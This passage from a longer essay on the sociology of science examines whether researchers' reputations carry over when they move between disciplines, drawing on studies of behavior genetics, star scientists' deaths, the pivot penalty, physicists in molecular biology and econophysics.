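Gautheron distinguished two aspects of *social capital*, the resources that people can draw on through their contacts. *Diversity* measured how many research areas a physicist's collaborators covered, beyond what the physicist's own range would predict. *Power* was the number of collaborators, with closer ones given more weight. Physicists with more diverse contacts changed more and were more likely to enter a new area, while those with more power changed less. Both associations with the change score were small. A difference of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation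 in the score, compared with about 0.29 standard deviations for diversity in a physicist's own expertise.

Older physicists and those with more co-authored papers also changed less. This fits Bourdieu's and Chubin's view better than Frickel and Gross's, since well-established physicists tended to stay in their research areas. Having a stable affiliation made no discernible difference after Gautheron adjusted for age, although he warns that the affiliation data were noisy. But a large network is not the same as high prestige, and all the factors together explained only 17% of the variation in change scores. Gautheron also included only physicists with at least five papers in each period, which excluded anyone who had left high-energy physics. His results therefore cover changes of direction within a field, and people who leave their field may be quite different.

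*Off the beaten path*, a study of entry into new fields, reached a conclusion closer to Frickel and Gross's. It found that researchers of above-average talent were more likely to make long jumps, while those who were merely productive were not especially likely to. Funding did not make entry more likely once the analysis accounted for differences between funded researchers and others. If the researchers who make the longest jumps are unusually able, selection could explain some of their later success, even if nobody in the new field had heard of them.

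In *Prizes and Productivity*, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics with similarly accomplished contenders who had not won it. The two groups published at similar rates until the award. Afterwards, the medallists published less, partly because they spent more time on unfamiliar topics. David Mumford, for example, won the medal in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry and later turned to computer vision. Because the contenders had comparable records, differences in ability probably don't explain the change. The prize probably gave winners the freedom to explore, as Frickel and Gross's theory would predict. Borjas and Doran did not test whether the new topics had less prestige than the old ones, or whether researchers working on those topics took the mathematicians more seriously because of the medal.

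Borjas and Doran's *Cognitive Mobility* examines what happened when many Soviet mathematicians came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. The newcomers were concentrated in certain subfields, and American mathematicians tended to move out of those subfields. Greater competition seems to have outweighed the chance to learn from the newcomers. This supports what Ben-David and Collins argue about crowding, but it gives no reason to think that the Americans moved down in prestige, since a crowded subfield can have high or low status.

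### Moves between whole disciplines

Le Pair (1980), in *Switching Between Academic Disciplines in Universities in the Netherlands*, used government records from around 1970 to compare the subject of each Dutch academic's degree with the department where they worked. Physics, chemistry, biology and pharmacy lost more people than they gained, while medicine, agricultural science, philosophy and the social sciences gained more than they lost. Chemists were by far the largest group of switchers, but among professors and associate professors, physicists narrowly outnumbered them. Le Pair also cites a 1973 US survey in which about twice as many people left the physical sciences as entered them.

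These figures are the best support for the claim that researchers move down the usual ranking, but they fit it only partly. Classics, history, and Dutch and German literature were also net exporters, though few people would place them above medicine. Mathematics, at the top of the usual ranking, was not among the clear exporters. Medicine was a major importer, although Americans rated it the most scientific field in the 2006 survey that Khan discusses. Chemists and biologists may have moved into medical departments because their laboratory skills were in demand there.

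Le Pair recognized that his figures could not show why people had switched. An imaginative physicist might enliven a dull department, or a weak physicist might move to a field with many vacancies. He thought the first explanation more likely, because most members of every department had trained in its own subject and would presumably hire an outsider only if they expected to benefit. That is reasonable, but they could have expected to benefit from either the candidate's skill or the reputation of physics.

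He also proposed a measure of a discipline's "interscientific merit", based on the share of senior posts that its graduates held in other departments, adjusted for how many graduates it produced. Physics scored highly, with 69 senior switchers. Philosophy and some languages did too, but their scores were each based on 16 people or fewer. Because this ranking is inferred from the moves themselves, it can't be used to test the status-gradient thesis.

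Hargens studied more people and adjusted for field size. He used a 1981 survey of people with American doctorates, leaving out administrators and those in jobs that discouraged self-directed research. The remaining 18,377 respondents represented about 221,300 people. He sorted them into 17 broad fields, which gave 272 possible routes from one field to another. Nobody had taken 111 of these routes, and half of all routes had 14 people or fewer. He then looked for routes taken by at least twice as many people as expected from the sizes of the two fields.

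Most of the large streams ran between fields with similar subjects or methods. Mathematics and the natural sciences exchanged few people with the social sciences and humanities. The only large stream between these two groups ran from the social sciences into mathematics, which is upward on the usual ranking. Three-quarters of the people in it had trained in social statistics and now worked in mathematical statistics, a closely related field. Hargens found no clear hierarchy among the disciplines. Many of the large streams had a large stream in the opposite direction, and the one-way streams did not form the chains that he would expect if some fields ranked above others.

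This counts against the thesis, but less than it first appears, because adjusting for size can hide a hierarchy. Suppose that 100 people move from physics to chemistry, 100 from physics to biology and 100 from chemistry to biology, and nobody moves back. Although this is a perfect downward pattern, Hargens's statistical model reproduces all three numbers exactly because it adjusts for physics having shrunk and biology having grown, so none of the streams looks unusually large. With 17 fields the fit would be looser, but the model would still absorb some of any general drift from one end of the ranking to the other. Distance between fields can also hide a hierarchy, because people may move from physics to chemistry and from chemistry to biology while few move directly from physics to biology.

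Hargens did find some hierarchy within disciplines. Among specialties at the physical end of chemistry, nearly all the large streams of scientists began in physical chemistry, and particle physics held a similar position among neighboring specialties in physics. He found no dominant specialty in mathematics. Following Hagstrom, he suggested that a shared theory lets scientists call one specialty more fundamental than another, and that no such theory connects all the disciplines. This explanation again depends more on useful ideas than on prestige. Schlenker's later evidence from mathematics even points the other way, since mathematicians at leading departments tended to move toward subfields whose status was rising.

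Job openings could produce many of the same patterns. D. Urban concluded from a survey of German academics that the labor market was the main cause of moves between fields. Hargens thought this was exaggerated, because job openings depend on intellectual developments. For instance, a medical school that starts to use radioactive tracers will advertise for people who understand them. A physicist who takes the job can truthfully say it was the best one available, even though a change in medical research created it.

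### How much of the thesis survives?

The idea that scientists move from high-prestige to low-prestige fields does not hold as a general rule. In the 1970s, physics and chemistry supplied many more people to other disciplines than they received, but the overall pattern of moves follows intellectual similarity between fields more closely than the usual prestige ranking. Physicists' later moves into biology, economics and other subjects may still fit the idea, and each needs its own explanation.

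These data leave the claim about authority largely untested. Le Pair and Hargens both compared people's degrees with their current jobs, so many of their switchers may have changed fields before they had any reputation to bring. A chemist who joins a medical department at 26 has a chemist's training and perhaps benefits from the standing of chemistry, but has not yet built a personal reputation. To test whether a reputation survives the move, researchers would need to follow people who already had one and find out how the new field received their work.

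## What decides whether a reputation counts in another field?

Panofsky's exchange rates fill a gap in Bourdieu's theory, which explains little about how people with different kinds of scientific capital compete in the same place. A geneticist and a psychologist who both study the inheritance of personality may use the same data, but they learned different standards of good work and want the approval of different colleagues. Panofsky proposed that no single kind of capital has a monopoly in an interdisciplinary field like theirs. Members compete for several kinds at once and over the exchange rates between them.

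Suppose a researcher has an amount K of reputation in one field, and people in a second field treat it as equal to eK in their own. The reputation carries over in full if the exchange rate e is 1 and counts for nothing if e is 0. The rate can be negative, because an association with one field sometimes discredits a researcher in another.

The comparison with money has limits. A physicist who impresses biologists usually keeps the respect of physicists, whereas a traveler who changes dollars into euros gives up the dollars. Two fields can also ignore each other's prizes, but two currencies can't both be worthless in terms of each other. Panofsky didn't try to measure recognition, so e is only a way of stating the idea.

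### Behavior genetics

Most of the behavior geneticists Panofsky interviewed sought recognition mainly in their home disciplines, so he called the field "inside out". The field also lacked the hundreds of university departments that neuroscience has, which left its members dependent on other disciplines for jobs. A leading psychologist in the field told Panofsky that he wanted to persuade other psychologists to use genetic methods without becoming geneticists.

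The exchange in this case therefore runs mostly from the newer field back to the older ones. Panofsky compared how well this exchange worked for psychologists, psychiatrists, molecular geneticists and animal researchers.

Among behavior geneticists, psychologists were the most successful at making their reputation in genetics count in another field, in their case mainstream psychology. In the 1970s many of them expected the science of brains and genes to replace "soft" psychology, and they attacked the mainstream. One recalled the view that nobody would listen "unless you hit them with a two-by-four." The takeover failed, but this helped them. Psychologists kept arguing about nature and nurture, so a genetic approach remained distinctive, and each criticism of it was an occasion for another paper or grant application. Psychology was also broad, and behavior geneticists applied the same methods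 to intelligence, divorce, religiosity and television watching. They controlled registries of twins and adoptees, which they could share with psychologists who wanted their own work to seem more scientific, and some former critics became partners.

Genetic research gained and then lost standing among psychiatrists. When one British researcher entered the field in the 1970s, people at the Medical Research Council told him it had no future. Supporters of biological explanations then came to dominate psychiatry, helped by twin, adoption and family studies which indicated that mental disorders were partly inherited. Once most psychiatrists accepted this, another such study no longer set its author apart, and by the mid-1980s the profession was more interested in treatments. Psychiatric geneticists began searching for particular genes and promised a great deal, but several well-publicized discoveries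 of genes associated with bipolar disorder failed to replicate. Panofsky writes that these researchers had mobilized scientific capital "on credit". They later emphasized the complexity of mental illness, partly to regain other psychiatrists' confidence.

Molecular geneticists had little to gain in their own field from studying behavior. Some prominent geneticists promised insights into behavior when they wanted public support for the Human Genome Project, but few of them studied it. In a 2002 survey that Panofsky cites, only 20 of the 166 genetic associations that had appeared in more than one publication concerned behavior, and all 20 involved psychiatric disorders. Geneticists considered behavioral traits messy compared with diabetes or high blood pressure. They had also spent decades distancing themselves from eugenics, while a few behavior geneticists kept reviving the connection by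 arguing that genes explain racial differences in IQ.

The controversy attracted some researchers. Dean Hamer, bored with cancer genetics, published a study in 1993 that linked genetic markers to male homosexuality, and he used the attention to build a career as a popular author. His case isn't typical, but it shows that the public can highly value work that a scientist's colleagues think little of.

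Among behavior geneticists, animal researchers had the most trouble carrying their reputations into other fields. They came from zoology, neuroscience, agricultural science and other disciplines, so they had no single home discipline where their reputations would count. They could alter an animal's genes and trace the effects on its brain, which is the kind of evidence neuroscientists want. But outsiders associated behavior genetics with correlations in human populations and with the dispute over IQ. Many scientists who studied genes and behavior in mice declined to call themselves behavior geneticists or attend the field's meetings. One interviewee avoided the word "intelligence" and described his subject as genes that affect memory. Another, whose standing suffered because of colleagues she had never worked with, was dismayed when people cited her research on mating in fruit flies as evidence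 that racial mixing reduces fertility.

### Rank inside the field

Psychologists supplied 18 of the 39 elected presidents of the Behavior Genetics Association and geneticists only three, although the usual ranking of the sciences would give molecular geneticists more authority in the field than psychologists. Human research also dominated the main textbooks and edited collections. When Panofsky asked people who studied humans to map the field, they tended to forget the animal researchers or mention them as an afterthought. He argues that rank within the field followed each group's ability to convert capital elsewhere. This is plausible, since a group that can turn its results into jobs and grants in its home discipline can presumably return to the field with more people and more papers.

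The presidencies only partly fit this argument. Animal researchers' reputations carried over least well, yet they held eleven presidencies, more than psychiatrists and geneticists combined. Panofsky points out that psychiatrists founded a separate society in 1992 and geneticists mostly stayed in their own, so neither group was competing hard for the post. But he does not compare the presidencies with each group's share of the members, and psychologists may have held the most partly because there were more of them.

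How much a reputation counted in other fields also affected what people studied. Because most members wanted to use their methods in other disciplines, they favored statistical tools that they could apply to many traits. They estimated the heritability of more and more traits (the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences account for), but seldom worked out the biological mechanisms. They published a great deal on IQ and almost nothing on rival conceptions of intelligence, such as Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences. Psychologists who rejected IQ had little use for their results, and few of them were allies.

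### What raises or lowers the rate

The example of behavior genetics suggests that the receiving field's needs matter more than the general prestige of the newcomer's discipline. Psychologists who wanted to look more scientific benefited from an association with genetics, but geneticists had no such need and gained little from an association with psychology. The need can also disappear, as it did in psychiatry once biological explanations had become dominant.

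Members of the same field may want different things from other disciplines. In *Field Theory and Interdisciplinarity*, Steinmetz (2017) says that American sociologists with high standing in their field tend to seek allies in prestigious disciplines such as economics and the natural sciences, while those with less standing more often look to history, anthropology or philosophy. If he is right, an economist's reputation will count for more with some sociologists than with others, and a newcomer's success will depend partly on which sociologists are in charge.

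A reputation from elsewhere should count for less in an autonomous field, because such a field makes newcomers meet its own standards. Steinmetz writes of "border controls" on the people and ideas that enter and leave a field, and he gives an example of how they can fail. In 1933, the year the Nazis took power, the sociologist Hans Freyer took charge of an institute in Leipzig, one of the largest and best-funded centers of historical research in Germany. He then established himself as a historian, although nobody had seen him as a candidate for a history chair before that year. The timing suggests that politics, rather than historians, gave him the opening.

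A field can apply its own standards only if it can test the work. Psychiatric geneticists enjoyed high expectations and borrowed standing until other researchers looked for the same genes and failed to find them. In a field where nobody can check a claim for twenty years, a reputation could support it for much longer. The size of the promise matters too. Molecular studies also disappointed psychologists, but Panofsky thinks this did them less damage because they had staked less on revolutionary results.

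Local standards can also work against an able newcomer. Karl Mannheim, the most prominent German sociologist of the early 1930s, considered the study of unique historical events and their causes the highest form of sociology. Most sociologists who worked this way had to leave Germany after 1933. American sociologists, who tended to look for general laws in present-day data, showed limited interest in the exiles' work, even though they shared a discipline. Steinmetz observes that scientific capital can gain or lose value when scholars cross national borders.

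### Exchange between equals

In his paper, Steinmetz mainly asks when contact between disciplines produces good ideas. He compared five periods in which historians and sociologists in France or Germany worked closely together, and concluded that exchange works best between people with similar standing in their own disciplines. Each side then has to take the other's objections seriously.

The history of sociology in France shows how the relative standing of disciplines can change. Before the First World War, Émile Durkheim, the leading French sociologist, argued that history could become a science only through comparison, and that it would then be indistinguishable from sociology. Most historians regarded sociology with mild disdain. The war killed many of Durkheim's followers, and his successor, Marcel Mauss, assured historians that sociologists did not want to take over their discipline.

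A younger generation of historians was also looking for allies. Marc Bloch and Lucien Febvre obtained chairs at Strasbourg, where Maurice Halbwachs held the first French university chair devoted solely to sociology. In 1929 Bloch and Febvre founded the journal *Annales*, and non-historians wrote 18% of its articles in the first decade. Bloch reviewed Halbwachs's first book on collective memory, Halbwachs responded to the review in his second, and Bloch wrote about collective memory in his history of feudal society.

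After 1945 the *Annales* historians became much more powerful. Their new leader, Fernand Braudel, kept calling for dialogue with sociologists, but in practice the historians borrowed techniques from the social sciences and paid little attention to the French sociology of the time.

Historians and sociologists in Nazi Germany had roughly equal power, and together they shifted attention from elites to ordinary people, but they also adapted their language and concepts to Nazi ideology. Steinmetz therefore considers autonomy, as well as equality, a precondition for good exchange between disciplines. He also thinks that exchanges organized by administrators or funders tend to be shallower, because the participants did not start from a problem of their own.

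Five cases from two disciplines can't establish a general rule, and Steinmetz doesn't claim that they do. His standard of fruitfulness includes ethical and aesthetic merit, so another scholar could rank the cases differently. He uses Bourdieu's theory himself, and he judges the merger of the two disciplines that formed around Bourdieu to be the most persuasive.

A newcomer can be influential without the exchange between fields being fruitful. If a highly regarded outsider joins a group with little standing, its members may adopt the outsider's methods quickly because few of them feel able to object. The outsider's reputation would then carry over at a high exchange rate, but the conditions that Steinmetz associates with good work would be missing.

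### When a field loses its star

The reputations of a field's established members can keep newcomers out. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined how much this matters in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying subfields whose leading figures had died. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen by measures such as funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. An algorithm that compares papers by title, abstract and subject keywords identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. The economists compared these with 31,142 subfields associated with similar scientists who were still alive.

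Their method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in a subfield's output after its star dies with the change over the same years in similar subfields that have not lost a star. If output falls by 2% in the subfield that lost its star and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect of the death is an increase of about 9%, because 0.98/0.90 is about 1.09.

After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Five years after the death, the increase was large enough to offset the decline. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the non-collaborators responsible for the increase had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were generally not beginners.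 They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research and papers from outside the subfield.

The stars did not seem to have excluded outsiders by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had served on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. But the effect was larger for more eminent stars. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, and by about 4%, too small to distinguish from zero, after the death of a less cited star. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure, even one who does nothing to stop them.

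Control of money and posts may matter more after a star scientist dies, when the star's former collaborators hold it. After the deaths of the more eminent stars, outsiders published about 14% more papers where few or no collaborators had recently served on NIH panels, but there was no increase where more collaborators had served. The increase also seemed smaller in subfields whose members worked on a narrow set of ideas or mostly wrote papers with one another. These comparisons are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that a newcomer's prospects depend on who can award grants and accept papers.

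Azoulay and colleagues did not test whether the newcomers' earlier reputations helped them. The newcomers' papers may have done well because these researchers brought better techniques, which would be a transfer of skill rather than reputation. The newcomers were also life scientists, so most had not moved as far as a physicist who takes up biology. Their total output did not increase, so they wrote these papers instead of others.

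### The cost of moving

Longer moves are usually expensive. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in Nature, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals that they cited before and after. Let a be a list of how often a new paper cites each journal, and b the same list for the researcher's earlier work. The distance between them is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

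The distance between the two lists of cited journals is 0 if they have the same proportions and 1 if they have no journals in common. For example, a researcher who used to cite only one physics journal and now cites that journal and a biology journal equally has moved a distance of about 0.29.

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to millions of papers. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. This citation penalty has grown over the past five decades and affects researchers at every career stage. It also appeared when scientists turned to COVID-19. The pandemic gave successful researchers a reason to change direction too, which makes it harder to attribute the penalty solely to struggling researchers being more likely to pivot.

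Productive senior researchers don't escape the penalty for changing fields, which suggests that reputations don't carry over in full. Reputation may still help, though. A famous physicist's first paper in biology may receive fewer citations than their physics papers because it is weaker, but still receive more than the same paper would have received from an unknown author.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised the data but raised other possible explanations, including changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned measuring how far researchers move by journal instead of by field. A physicist who starts citing biology papers from Nature, which covers both subjects, may appear to have hardly moved.

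*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, a 2026 study of PhD admissions, found that changing discipline can also put people at a disadvantage before they have much of a reputation to lose. A letter from a recommender who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. Such a letter could give applicants the benefit of the recommender's reputation in the field. It could also show that they had already learned something about the field, or that a demanding judge had selected them. Applicants who enrolled in a new discipline were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to do exceptionally influential research.

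These results seem to conflict with those of Shi and Evans (2023) in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*. They used tens of millions of papers and patents to model which topics and cited journals usually appear together. Work with unexpected combinations was more likely to be among the 10% most cited, and it tended to come from outsiders in distant disciplines.

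Both findings can be true, because one is about the typical move and the other is about where rare successes come from. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 papers, outsiders write 100 and insiders write 900. Ten of the outsiders' papers are surprising, and three of these become highly cited, along with one of the other 90. Insiders write 63 highly cited papers, three of them surprising. Outsiders then succeed 4% of the time, compared with 7% for insiders, but they write half of the surprising papers that become highly cited. People who remember the outsiders' successes may expect too much of the next outsider.

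### What citations miss

Citations are an incomplete measure of authority. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which used predicted citations to estimate the impact of research ideas, notes that citations vary between fields, depend partly on social and institutional dynamics, and do not fully capture originality or relevance to policy and medicine. A scientist who advises a minister or decides which young researchers to hire may have a lot of influence that citations don't measure. Grants are one alternative measure. Azoulay and colleagues counted NIH awards as well as papers, and found that awards linked to outsiders' work rose by about 12% after a star scientist's death.

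Citation counts also combine approval with criticism. Behavior geneticists gained publications by replying to their opponents, who presumably had to cite the work they were attacking. Refusals of recognition are even harder to count. When mouse researchers declined an invitation to a behavior genetics meeting, their refusal did not appear in the citation record, and Panofsky learned of it only by interviewing the person who had invited them.

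Some of a leading scientist's authority shows in the work that other people decide not to do. While the stars in the life sciences were alive, nobody could tell from their citation counts which papers outsiders were holding back. Even a complete count of citations, grants and posts would not separate the effect of a newcomer's reputation from the effect of the quality of their work.

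## What happened when physicists entered biology, economics and network research?

Physicists have taken up many other subjects, and in three of them their arrival led to long arguments about whether they deserved the attention they received. From the 1930s, some moved into biology and helped to found molecular biology. In the 1990s, others began to apply statistical physics to markets, under the name *econophysics*, and to networks of acquaintances, web pages and proteins. Biologists, economists and sociologists responded very differently, and the prestige of physics alone cannot explain why, since all the newcomers came from physics. The comparison is imperfect, because the public standing of physics also changed over those sixty years, especially after the atomic bomb.

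### Physicists in biology

Many physicists had a low opinion of biology. According to the historical essay *Biophysics*, the Victorian physicist P. G. Tait wrote of "minds debauched by the so-called science of biology", and Ernest Rutherford classed all science as either physics or stamp-collecting. Other physicists therefore saw a move into biology as a step down.

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist who had studied with Niels Bohr, hoped to find paradoxes in living things like those that had led physicists to quantum mechanics. He never found one, and, as *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball* recounts, he eventually accepted that organisms obey ordinary physics and chemistry. But the search led him to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and he and Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, used them to show that bacteria mutate at random.

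In 1943, Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria, each from a few cells, then exposed them to a phage and counted the survivors. If contact with the phage made some bacteria resistant, every cell would have the same small chance of surviving, and the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If resistance came from random mutations before the exposure, the counts would be much more uneven, because a mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation ten generations earlier leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The counts varied far more than they would in a Poisson distribution, so the mutations had occurred before the exposure. Delbrück's mathematical skill clearly carried over from physics, and it helped to answer a question that bacteriologists were already arguing about.

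Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, considers X-ray crystallography the most important contribution from physics. Crystallographers pass X-rays through a crystal or fiber and infer the arrangement of its atoms from the resulting pattern. Francis Crick, a physicist, and James Watson, a biologist, relied on such patterns to work out the structure of DNA in 1953.

Olby also lists the training of eleven founders of molecular biology. Only Crick, Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins had trained only in physics. William Astbury, Rosalind Franklin and Linus Pauling had trained in both physics and chemistry, Max Perutz in chemistry, Luria in medicine, and Watson, François Jacob and Jacques Monod in biology. Olby concludes that the only physicists with a major influence were those who immersed themselves in biology. Biochemists also supplied essential techniques. Erwin Chargaff, for example,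 used chromatography to measure the four bases in DNA from different organisms. The proportions he found did not fit the accepted theory that DNA repeated the same four units, a structure too monotonous to carry much hereditary information.

Grote, Onaga and colleagues (2021), in *The molecular vista*, give chemistry even more of the credit. They use the word "mythology" for the story that physicists read Erwin Schrödinger and then revolutionized biology, and they cite Nicolas Rasmussen's argument that biologists were as responsible as physicists for bringing physics into biology.

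Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who moved into biology, said that they had brought an attitude, the conviction that "mysteries can be solved", rather than any skills from physics. Harold Varmus, then director of the National Institutes of Health, quoted him in a 1999 lecture. Smith (2005), in *Origins of molecular neurobiology*, finds that physicists discovered no new physical principles in biology, but that their mind-set proved valuable. They do not seem to have passed on all of their habits, however. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* points out that molecular biologists did not adopt the precise, standardized language of physics, and named genes chaotically for decades.

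If Szilard was right, transferred skill is hard to distinguish from selection. Physics may teach people to expect hard problems to have solutions, or it may attract people who already expect this. Confident people are also more likely to leave an established career for a subject they don't know.

### Did biologists borrow the authority of physics?

Evelyn Fox Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, argued that physics was a social resource for biologists as well as an intellectual one. Biologists could claim some of the authority of physics for their own work by adopting physicists' language and ambitions and by invoking their names. On this account, biologists had a reason to welcome physicists apart from what they could do in the laboratory, much as the psychologists in Panofsky's study benefited from an association with genetics.

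Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944) is a good test of whether prestige carries over between fields. In 1935 Delbrück and two colleagues had proposed a physical model of the gene, but they published it in the proceedings of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences, which were almost impossible to find for years. Schrödinger, who had shared the 1933 Nobel Prize in Physics, presented the model to a much larger audience. *Deep Reads*, an essay on books about molecular genetics, cites Perutz's verdict that the true parts of Schrödinger's book were not original and that most of the original parts were already known to be false. Yet Watson, Crick and Wilkins all said the book had influenced them.

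If Perutz was right, the book's influence did not come from new results, and Schrödinger's name probably helped it find readers. But it was also short, readable and in English, so an unknown author might have done well with it too. The scientists' memories may also be unreliable. Edward Yoxen, whom Olby cites, argued that they reinterpreted the book later, and that its first readers thought it was mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* quotes the suggestion that the new science was "furnishing itself with such prestigious founders" as Bohr and Schrödinger. In that case, some of their authority came after the discoveries and cannot explain them.

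Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist who directed the natural sciences program at the Rockefeller Foundation, introduced the term "molecular biology" in 1938 for the research he wanted to support. According to *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, he funded physicists, chemists and mathematicians who were willing to work on biological questions with their new instruments. Many historians credited this program with a central role in creating the discipline.

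In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am disputed this. She described the program as a "colonization" of biology by physics, in which the Rockefeller Foundation paid carefully chosen scientists to apply physical techniques to biological problems (García Deister, 2011, *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada*). She accepted that this accelerated the study of life at the molecular level, but thought its contribution to the discipline that emerged in the 1960s was smaller than it appeared. In Olby's summary, she saw physicists as members of a high-status field who believed they were conquering a low-status one, and whose power rested on instruments they were qualified to operate. She attributed the eventual success of molecular biology to biological thinking.

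Yoxen, Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst each published a reply. Olby agreed that physicists' move into biology had a social side, but he found no evidence that their instrument-based research lacked biological thinking. Fuerst argued that physicists supplied techniques and that physics also helped define which problems molecular biologists would study. Yoxen thought the foundation organized its grants around selected problems partly to change what counted as an explanation in biology. Robert Kohler disagreed, arguing that Weaver cared less about particular problems than about people who could work across disciplines.

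The replies show that the physicists did more than operate machines, but they do not show that power was irrelevant. If Yoxen and Fuerst are right, a rich patron and the example of physics helped decide which questions mattered. In that case, physicists' success in answering those questions would be weaker evidence that biologists had wanted them answered.

By the 1960s molecular biologists had influence of their own. In 1968 a working group asked the British government for more money and new centers of excellence. The group had been set up at the urging of John Kendrew, who had determined the structure of the protein myoglobin. Its report described molecular biology as based largely on the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics, and did not list biology. Some biochemists were outraged. One had described molecular biologists as biochemists "practising without a licence", and a committee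 under Hans Krebs welcomed the money but insisted that the subject was part of biochemistry. Abir-Am, in *The politics of macromolecules*, interprets this rivalry as partly a dispute about where scientific authority comes from. Crick, however, said he called himself a molecular biologist because he was tired of telling clergymen who asked that he was a mixture of crystallographer, biophysicist, biochemist and geneticist.

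Other physicists gained little authority from the move. In 1967 Sergei Feitelberg, a physicist at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, complained that doctors needed physicists but treated them as "glorified" technicians, "dignified only by the strangeness of [their] doings". Varmus quoted this complaint to reject it, and said that the National Institutes of Health should invest more in technology based on physics. But *Biophysics* also places hospital physicists low in the medical hierarchy and in the esteem of other physicists. Doctors evidently valued their skill with radiation, but the prestige of physics did not give them authority in medicine, which had its own strong hierarchy.

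### Econophysics

Economists had learned from physicists before econophysics existed. Irving Fisher, who received Yale's first doctorate in economics in 1891, studied under the physicist Willard Gibbs. Fischer Black, who had trained in physics, worked with the economist Myron Scholes on how to price an option, the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Economists were already working on this problem, and the formula the two published in 1973 became a standard part of economics.

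The physicist H. Eugene Stanley introduced the word "econophysics" in the mid-1990s for a movement that mostly remained within physics. Its members had more success with financial markets than with other parts of the economy, because markets produce large amounts of data. They found that big price changes are much more common than a bell curve predicts, and that a *power law* often describes them better. Under a power law, the probability of a change larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 3, for example, a change larger than 2x is one-eighth as likely as a change larger than x.

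Other econophysicists treated money like the energy of molecules in a gas. In the simplest models, people meet at random and pass money to one another, while the total stays fixed. Their holdings then settle into the distribution

P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T),

where m is a person's money and T is the average. Most people end up with less than the average and a few with much more, even though everyone follows the same rules.

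In *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), Gallegati, Keen and two other economists criticized this work, though they sympathized with the movement and credited it with important empirical results. They thought that physicists ignored earlier work in economics, resisted rigorous statistics, and expected to find universal laws in too many places. They also objected to models like the one above because a gas conserves energy when its molecules collide, whereas an economy produces new goods and banks create money when they lend.

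Their statistical complaint concerned how physicists identified power laws. A power law forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so many physicists plotted their data in this way and looked for one. But a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, can look almost the same. On such a graph its slope is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. If σ is 3, the slope changes by only about 0.5 while x increases a hundredfold. With noisy data, this slight curve is easy to mistake for a straight line.

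Physicists gave two quite different replies to the criticism. *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007), an encyclopedia article, called much of it constructive and thanked economists for pointing out older work, which it said physicists now cited routinely. It still defended graphs as a good way to find patterns that formal tests might miss.

McCauley's *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"* was more combative. He conceded that money is not conserved, but said that most leading groups did not assume it was. He also agreed that physicists had expected universal exponents without good reason, since the exponents for large price changes ranged from about 2 to 7 across markets. But he thought it safer to ignore economics textbooks than to learn from them, and predicted that econophysics would displace standard theory. He proposed that economics students take courses in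 statistical physics, differential equations and cell biology, and that departments make room for these courses partly by dropping microeconomics and macroeconomics. Each side recommended the skills it already had, as Bourdieu would have expected.

McCauley's prediction has not come true. Ormerod, one of the four original critics, found in *Ten years after “Worrying trends in econophysics”* (2016) that econophysics still lacked influence with economists and policy makers, and that the same weaknesses remained obstacles. He also wrote that many econophysicists expected good science to win recognition on its own, without considering what policy makers wanted. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) likewise attributes the field's limited influence to both economists' skepticism about outsiders and physicists' answers to questions "which no economist asked". Gingras and Schinckus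 used citation data to study how the specialty established itself in *The Institutionalization of Econophysics in the Shadow of Physics* (2012), whose title reflects the specialty's dependence on physics. The economists' 2006 critique also appeared in a physics journal, *Physica A*.

Physicists had more success when they worked with economists. Stanley and two other physicists joined the economist Xavier Gabaix to explain why large trades and large price changes follow power laws. They published the theory in 2006 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's most selective journals. Gabaix's participation could have improved the work, made it more readable to economists or helped it get serious consideration, so we can't tell from the paper's success how much his reputation mattered.

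It can also be hard to tell whether economists are rejecting good work. One group of physicists and economists modeled a stock market crash as a *critical phenomenon*, like the loss of magnetism in iron when it is heated to a certain temperature. They proposed that before a crash at time t_c, the logarithm of the price follows

A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ),

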